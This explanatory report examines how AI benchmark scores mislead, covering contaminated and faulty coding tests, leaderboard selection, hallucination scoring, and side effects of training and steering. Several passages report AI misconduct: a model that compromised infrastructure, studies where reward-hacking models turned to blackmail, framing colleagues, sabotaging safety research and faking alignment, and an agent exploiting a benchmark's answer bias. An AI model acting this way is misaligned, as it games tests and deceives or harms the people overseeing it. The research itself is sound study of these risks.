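The scorer was only part of the cause. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. The independent investigation was also limited, because the investigators spent six days on site, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read much of the material.

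### Answers in the training data and faults in the tests

Contamination and faulty tests push coding benchmark scores in opposite directions. Contamination means that test questions or their answers have entered a model's training data, which inflates the score whether or not the developer intended it. A model that can solve 60 of 100 tasks unaided and reproduce memorized answers to 10 others will score 70. Faulty tests are a measurement error rather than a form of gaming, and they can reject correct work. A model that solves 70 of the 100 tasks but has 10 of its solutions wrongly rejected will score 60.

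SWE-bench Verified has had both problems. It consists of 500 real faults and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes if the revised program passes a set of automatic tests. Passing doesn't mean that the project's maintainers would accept the change. The original human solutions are public, so they can easily end up in training data. To stop models from looking up the answers, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project. These precautions prevent cheating during the test, but they can't remove what a model learned beforehand.

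OpenAI audited the benchmark in early 2026 and concluded that it no longer meaningfully measured coding ability. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. This means that at least 16% of the full benchmark, or about 82 of its 500 problems, had faulty tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

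OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

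The faults were of four main kinds:

- Some tests demanded details of the code that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected many solutions that worked.
- Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Other instructions were misleading, pointing towards the wrong behaviour or contradicting the tests.
- Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

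Only the last of these inflates scores. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the figure in the agent review was 4.1%. Most of the faults therefore make models look worse than they are.

The scores nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the total. With the engineers' figure, the minimum is 14.4%. Both minimums exceed the corresponding share of tasks whose main fault was a weak test, so the model probably passed some tests that reviewers considered too strict or unfair. It may have guessed the unstated requirement or seen the original solution in training. The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tests. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but if a model repeatedly supplied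 details missing from the instructions, that would be good evidence of contamination.

Both problems harm people who act on the wrong score, including OpenAI, which uses such results in its safety and release decisions. Neither creates a new harm for the model's users.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a score without changing any model. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A rating formula turns the votes into a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the operators let a few companies test many versions privately without having to publish every result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

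If all 27 versions were equally good, each rating would still differ a little from the true level because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977 to the 27th power, or about 54%. This leaves a 46% chance that at least one version scores higher than that. On average, the highest rating is almost exactly two standard errors above the true level.

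| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best score over the true level, in standard errors | In rating points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

A rival that submits one equally good model would therefore score 20 points lower on average. More votes reduce the advantage, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. New votes after release would also reveal whether a lead was due only to luck. The calculation does not estimate how much Meta gained, since its versions surely differed in quality.

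This practice takes attention and perhaps customers away from competitors, and users may choose a model that is worse than they think. Singh and colleagues propose that the operators publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. By the calculation above, a limit of three would reduce the expected lead from 2 standard errors to 0.85. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could then allow for the number of attempts.

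Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their complaint began when one of Cohere's own models seemed to appear in too few contests, and they asked the operators about it in November 2024. The operators responded the next month by publishing a policy that promised to sample models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say they still saw disparities. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses and that some of the problems may have built up gradually as the operators made concessions to large companies.

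Frequent testing also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 29.7%. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting to the leaderboard, but part of the gain is probably real, since a model that learns what these visitors want is more useful to people with similar requests. The gain is overstated when someone reads the ranking as a measure of general quality.

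### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

Cheating on a test would matter more if it changed how a model behaved elsewhere. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, researchers call it "emergent misalignment". In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have this effect. They first trained a model on synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. As the model learned to exploit the tests, it also began to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to agree with its training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent across all the study's evaluations.

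Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment in 2026 with four openly available models. The models consistently learned to exploit the tests, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. The researchers agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made part of their results hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in a simpler setting. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 a set of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about how to exploit those tests. They then measured its behaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios,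 and another AI model rated the results on eight scales. Jose and Stastny averaged these eight ratings and the measures from the first two situations into one score, with higher values for worse behaviour.

The models that learned to cheat began behaving worse at about the same point in training as they began cheating. Models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes showed no such change. Because of this comparison, the experiment is the best evidence here that raising a score, in this case the pass rate on faulty tests, can worsen behavior that the score doesn't measure.

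When the training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but in other settings it behaved about the same as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same remedy effective, whereas Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. Afterwards it described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, so by the usual tests the method had worked. Yet once these models learned to cheat, they behaved worse than models trained without the documents. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs for the others, where higher is worse. If the documents had no effect, all four runs would score above the other five by chance once in 126 times.

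Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and every problem in the set rewarded cheating, so their setup was far from ordinary training. Studies with other designs provide some evidence. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that a model trained to game rewards for code also flattered users more, though nothing in its training directly rewarded flattery. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that signs of a model reasoning about how to exploit its reward appear before sustained cheating, and rise and fall with misbehaviour outside coding. This second finding is a correlation across stages of training and does not establish what caused the misbehaviour.

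OpenAI found a similar pattern in its records after the break-in at Hugging Face. During a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, training rewarded attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and these attempts became more common. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the model did in July. It has not reported comparing that model with an otherwise identical one that never received those rewards, so the link is plausible but unproven.

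## What a single score hides about the task itself

Even a score that nobody has gamed leaves out much about the task. A system that succeeds on 60% of its attempts may report that it failed on the other 40%, or it may give confident wrong answers. It may fail the same tasks every time or different ones, and it may cost several times as much to run as another system with the same success rate. Testers often have this information but lose it when they record each attempt only as a pass or a fail.

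### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know", so answering gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, it would gain about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers.

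Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep "hallucinating", or producing plausible falsehoods, partly because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but its marking guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

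If a wrong answer loses m points, a model with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)m for answering. This is positive only when p is greater than m/(1 + m). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
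|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for errors, as did earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to this practice. The first is to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily does best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains does best when it is high. A model given the penalty can adjust and might do best at every level. The second change is to apply penalties in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests, which have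 little influence while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. They acknowledge that marking answers as right, wrong or "don't know" still gives trivial and dangerous errors the same mark.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

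| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 26 |
| No specific answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, leads by two points on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models score lower than a program that always answers "I don't know". However, neither model was told of any such penalty, and either might have declined more questions if it had been.

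When a developer makes a model guess more often, the same change produces both extra right answers and extra wrong ones. OpenAI's comparison of two finished models shows that an accuracy score omits a very large difference in errors, but it does not establish that o4-mini was made to guess more often.

### Questions that a model should not answer

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the right response is to ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions of this kind, drawn from 20 datasets. Some lacked essential information, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted the information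 before the final question.

One study measured how often models abstained when they should have, whether by saying they did not know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Larger models were hardly any better at this than smaller ones.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, were worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Giving the models more room to reason raised their accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made abstention worse.

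These comparisons are better evidence of a trade-off than OpenAI's table, because each starts from one model and adds one kind of training. But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. A small language model classified responses as abstentions or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. Carefully worded standing instructions raised the abstention rate, so part of the loss may be recoverable without retraining.

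Researchers disagree about the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failures to a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports instead that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. The second account better fits an observation in AbstentionBench that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer anyway. If that is typical, training that rewards models for declining bad questions could help even if it doesn't make them better at detecting those questions.

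Newer models do better on at least one test that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced 6,000 factual questions and an index that runs from −100 to 100. The index penalises wrong answers but not declined questions, and its symmetrical range implies that a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. Only three models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025.

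In April 2026, *All evaluations*, a rankings page from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%. On the index it came third with 20, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. These numbers imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was at most 56%, so its error rate was at most about 23%.

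By September, the two rankings nearly matched. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* then listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index, by 44 to 43. The best accuracy and the best index had both risen since April, so higher accuracy at the top had not required more errors. But the questions in this test have answers, so the improvement does not show whether newer reasoning models notice when a user has left something out.

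Counting only errors would be just as misleading as counting only right answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer almost every question, which makes it safe to consult but rarely useful.

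### One attempt or many

A success rate usually describes a single attempt at each task. Researchers can learn more by running n attempts and counting the number c that succeed. The success rate of one attempt, called pass@1, is c/n. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts fail. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Researchers average the result over all tasks in a benchmark.

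Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get at each task. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the second model scores higher, 50% to 30%. But the first reaches 51% with two attempts and 97% with ten, while the second stays at 50%.

Post-training seems to move models from the first pattern towards the second. It follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Earlier studies found that post-trained models gained accuracy but lost coverage in mathematics and coding. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in agents. It compared 14 base models, which had only the initial training, with their post-trained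 versions on three tool-use benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task.

One of the benchmarks, WebShop, asks an agent to find and buy a product that matches a set of instructions. For the largest Gemma 4 model in the study, gemma-4-31B, post-training had these effects:

| Share of WebShop tasks, 128 attempts each | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on every attempt | 0% | 26.0% |
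| Solved on some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |
| Coverage (solved at least once) | 87.6% | 56.0% |

The post-trained model succeeded more often when each model had one attempt, but the base model overtook it at about three attempts. With a smaller Gemma 4 model, the base version was still behind the post-trained version after 128 attempts.

Oh and colleagues summarise such changes in a measure they call the sharpening tax. For a budget of K attempts, they first calculate how much a model gains from retrying:

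S(K) = the average, for k from 1 to K − 1, of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

The tax is positive when post-training reduces coverage, but also when the post-trained model reaches the same coverage sooner, so post-training did not necessarily reduce coverage in all 36 cases. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it solves 50% of tasks with one attempt, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. The post-trained model solves 87.5% of the tasks every time and never solves the others. For a budget of three attempts, S is 0.5 for the base model and 0 for the post-trained one, so the tax is 0.5. Yet the post-trained model is better with one or two attempts and equally good with three. Oh and colleagues point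 out the two meanings and separate them in their appendix, but the total of 36 combines them.

The comparison also depends on the test conditions. The researchers switched off the post-trained models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. They did so because they counted attempts, and a thinking model uses more computation per attempt. When they switched thinking on for two models on one benchmark, coverage improved, but the base models still caught up at a large number of attempts.

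The two kinds of model also ran in different harnesses, the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its tool calls. The base models used a harness written for them, which accepted tool calls in a simpler format. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, another of the three benchmarks, this harness raised the average coverage of eight base models at 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models kept each benchmark's standard harness because they tended to do worse with the new one. Each kind of model therefore had a harness that suited it, but the results describe the model and harness together.

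Since the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, the comparison can't identify which part of post-training caused the loss. A smaller experiment comes closer. Oh and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two puzzle games by reinforcement learning and measured it before and after. They tried two training algorithms; these are the averages over five runs for one of them, PPO:

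| | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| After standard training | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| After training with adjusted sampling | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Standard training more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt but cut coverage across many attempts by 15 to 22 percentage points. Because only the training changed, it clearly left anyone who would have used many attempts worse off.

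The last row shows that part of the loss is avoidable. In that version, the model's choices during training were more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on puzzles it had mastered. This kept it from settling too early on a few routines. With both algorithms, accuracy and coverage were higher than after standard training, though coverage never returned to its original level.

Many users would still be right to prefer the post-trained model. Coverage helps only users who can make repeated attempts and recognise the successful one, as when a program can check a mathematical proof. A WebShop attempt ends in a purchase, so no customer would let an agent buy 128 products in the hope that one was right.

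For such a customer, consistency matters more than coverage. Researchers measure consistency as the chance that all k attempts succeed, and post-training improved it in Oh and colleagues' study. A success rate doesn't show consistency either. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, cites an agent whose score on the benchmark τ-bench fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, the second figure would have been under 2%. The agent must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a buyer would want to know which ones.

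### Work that passes but runs slowly

Some tests measure the quality of the work but record only whether it passed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query and awards a pass if the time is below a limit, so a query that barely qualifies and one that runs ten times faster get the same mark. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that 18 of the 89 tests compare a quantity with a limit in this way.

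They re-ran 13 of these tasks with four models, three times each, changing the tests only so that they printed the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on passes and failures. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Someone who ran that program every day would notice the difference, but the benchmark score does not show it.

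The pass rate leaves out speed, but nothing in the experiment suggests that raising the pass rate made the programs slower. With three runs per task, the differences on individual tasks are more reliable than any overall ranking. The problem may also be confined to certain benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found no tests of this kind in small samples from three others, including SWE-bench Verified.

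A pass mark set at human level can also hide differences between the best systems. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns more points. When Dong and colleagues marked each run only by whether it beat the median human contestant, they could not separate the top ten models statistically. The original contest scores divided the same ten into three groups. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models somewhat but gave 89% of the earlier ones zero on every task.

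One proposal is a graded score that gives extra credit for beating the human reference. For a quantity such as speed, the score is the logarithm of a program's improvement over a baseline, divided by the logarithm of the reference solution's improvement. If the reference is twice as fast as the baseline, a program that is four times as fast as the baseline scores 2. The score is capped at 3 so that no single task dominates the average.

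### Tokens and money

A success rate also leaves out what each attempt cost. Dong and colleagues could calculate this for four of the agents in the statistically tied top ten of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and their median costs per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The agent that was cheapest per run used the model with the highest price per token, so it must have used far fewer tokens than the others.

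Cutting tokens does not necessarily lower the bill either. Coding agents run searches and tests whose output can be long, so several companies sell or give away software that compresses it before the model reads it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested such software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main experiment compared what Anthropic charged for 2,908 runs on 103 tasks, with each run starting from an identical copy of the code. The most aggressive compression removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Across tasks, the reduction in tokens was almost unrelated to the change in cost, with a correlation of 0.15.

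Tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save little more than 1%. Most of the cost came from text that the agent resends to the model at every step, including its standing instructions and tool descriptions. The provider caches this text, charging 1.25 times the normal input price to store it and a tenth of the normal price to reread it.

The compression could also change what the agent did next. If it removed a line the model needed, the agent might search again, and each extra step meant rereading everything before it. Suppose an agent has 50,000 tokens of stored text and compression removes 2,000 early on. Storing and later rereading those tokens would have cost about 1.6 times the normal price, so removing them saves the equivalent of about 3,200 tokens. One extra step rereads the remaining 48,000 at a tenth of the normal price, which costs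 the equivalent of 4,800. That step costs more than the compression saved, even before counting the text the agent writes.

A company that judged the software by tokens removed would see its score improve and its bill rise after the same change. The paired design shows that the change did shift costs, though modestly. Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, also report that aggressive compression reduced the number of tasks completed in a small set of Go programming problems, but the evidence for this is weak. Three tasks were solved only without compression and none were solved only with it, and a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four.

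Leaderboards that report accuracy without cost give developers a reason to spend heavily for small gains. CLEAR, a 2025 study by Mehta, tested six leading agents on 300 business tasks. According to an article on Hugging Face's website, the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives with comparable performance. A configuration counted as efficient if no other matched it on both accuracy and cost and beat it on at least one. A company that switches from an efficient configuration to the most accurate one therefore pays more for its higher score.

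Higher spending does not always buy even a small gain in accuracy. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one agent succeeded on 40% for $1,577 and another on 42% for $171, or about $13 per completed task compared with $1.36. A ranking by accuracy alone would show that the more expensive agent did slightly worse, but not how much more it cost.

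When accuracy rises with cost, a buyer can calculate the price of each additional success. Suppose an efficient agent costs $1 per task, and one that is five percentage points more accurate costs $4.40. For every 100 tasks, the buyer pays $340 more for the second agent and gets five more right, or $68 per additional success. That may be worth paying if a failure would lose a customer, but it is expensive if an employee could correct the failure in a minute.

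## Changes in behaviours that training or steering did not target

Training can change how a model handles requests that the benchmark doesn't contain. For example, a support chatbot that learns to give shorter answers might stop mentioning that refunds take ten days. Researchers call an unintended change in behaviour an off-target effect. It may be harmful, harmless or welcome, and it is a drawback only if someone needed the old behaviour.

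### Why one change moves several behaviours

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and many of the same weights take part in writing code, answering history questions and refusing dangerous requests. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from what the developers want. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

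Whether a gradient step that trains one task harms another depends on the angle between the two tasks' gradients. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its safety loss is (1, 2), and the gradient of its instruction-following loss is (1, −1). A safety step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). To a first approximation, this lowers the safety loss by 0.5 and raises the instruction-following loss by 0.1. If the instruction-following gradient were (1, 1) instead, the same step would lower that loss by 0.3, so both abilities would improve.

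In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the harmful case gradient interference. They regard it as one of several causes of lost ability, alongside poor training data and badly calibrated refusals. Gradient interference doesn't require a fixed budget of effort, unlike the neglect in the economic models.

The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities that comes with training a model towards desired behaviour. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, credits the name to OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2022 model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. OpenAI measured declines on public benchmarks after this training, and one of its remedies was to mix in some of the original text-prediction training. The term covers only lost abilities, whereas off-target effects also include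 changes in habits, such as how often a model gives an unrequested warning.

### Mapping the side effects of steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To make a model more concise, researchers average its activations on prompts that call for concise answers, then subtract its average activations on prompts that call for the opposite. The result is the steering direction, and they add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model writes. Every later layer receives the altered activations, including layers that contribute to behaviours other than concision.

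Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the consequences in three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours and built a "cross-effect matrix" for each model. A row stands for the behaviour they steered, a column for a behaviour they measured, and the entry for the effect of one on the other. They filled in the matrix as follows:

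1. They kept only the steering directions that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.
2. For each direction, they found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
3. At each strength, the model wrote four answers to each of up to 96 prompts. These ranged from coding problems to emotional support and borderline-harmful requests.
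4. A separate AI model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes over all prompts.

If the fitted score for explanation depth rises from 2.0 at the weakest setting to 2.5 at the strongest, the effect is +0.5. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in a random direction moved scores by only about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative moved 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent moved 9.

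Because only the steering changed, the comparisons show that it caused these effects, but not that the effects were drawbacks. Steering towards initiative, for example, also made explanations deeper and answers less concise, which a user who wanted initiative might like. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrices. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, so it does not explain all the side effects.

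Some effects were also asymmetric. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common check for side effects measures the angle between two steering directions, but it can't predict this asymmetry because the angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered. The best measure of this kind explained at most 23% of the variance in effects.

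Steering towards behaviour A can raise behaviour B even when steering towards B lowers A, because the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the direction used to measure it. Suppose steering towards A adds (1, 0) to the activations and steering towards B adds (0, 1). For activations (x, y), let the amount of A be x − 0.5y and the amount of B be 0.5x + y. Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. These effects occur even though the steering directions are at right angles, which is usually taken to mean that steering towards one behaviour won't affect the other.

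Ong and colleagues used this distinction to forecast side effects, working from ordinary, unsteered text. They trained a simple detector for each behaviour, along with a formula for how a change at one layer affects a later one. For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple ranking of behaviours by how much they usually change was better at finding the largest effects. The forecast can help a developer choose which behaviours to test, but the developer still needs to run the tests.

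All of these results depend on an AI judge. A second AI judge agreed closely with it (rank correlation 0.93), but human raters reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The side effects are real changes in the judge's scores, but it is less certain that people would notice them. The three models are also far smaller than leading commercial systems, which may respond differently.

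### Losses that differ from task to task

A developer can switch steering off, but training changes the model itself. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Yuan trained a model with about 4 billion weights on 549 pairs about company filings. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool.

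The model then took three tests of 160 questions each. Yuan repeated the training eight times from the same starting point, with different random seeds.

| Task | Required output | Covered by the training pairs? | Accuracy before → after | Change in points (90% interval across runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and filing date | No | 97.50% → 96.95% | −0.55 (−2.07 to +0.98) |
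| Tool call | A tool and its arguments | Yes | 98.75% → 95.23% | −3.52 (−4.56 to −2.47) |
| Routing | One of five labels | No | 93.75% → 63.59% | −30.16 (−35.65 to −24.66) |

The average loss is about 11 points, but none of the three tasks had a loss close to that. Routing accuracy fell in every run, though its final value varied from 49% to 77%. Sometimes the model invented a label, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, that had the right style but was not one of the five. Yuan suggests that routing lost most because a bare label is least like the long answers that the training favoured. This fits the results, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Extraction may also have had an advantage, since at least half of its questions covered a company and section that appeared together in the preference data.

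Poor scoring can overstate losses as well as gains. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact matching, partly because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted equivalent answers, accuracy was 99%.

Off-target effects can also be gains. In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents try to improve an open model, Qwen3-Omni-30B. Each agent had 24 hours and eight graphics processors per attempt to raise the model's score on one of eight tasks, which involved images, sound, video or software repair. The researchers then tested the resulting models on two benchmarks from other categories, chosen in advance. The average score on these two benchmarks fell in 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task, rose in 22 and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of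 4.8.

One agent raised a model's score for reasoning about images from 41.9% to 44.7%, but the model's score for reasoning about sound fell by 9.9 points.

The model with the biggest loss had trained for a benchmark in which 91.6% of the correct answers were option D, and it chose D for 65.9% of the questions. A habit of answering D would hurt it on other multiple-choice tests, so the loss may have come from exploiting that one benchmark rather than from a conflict between hearing and sight.

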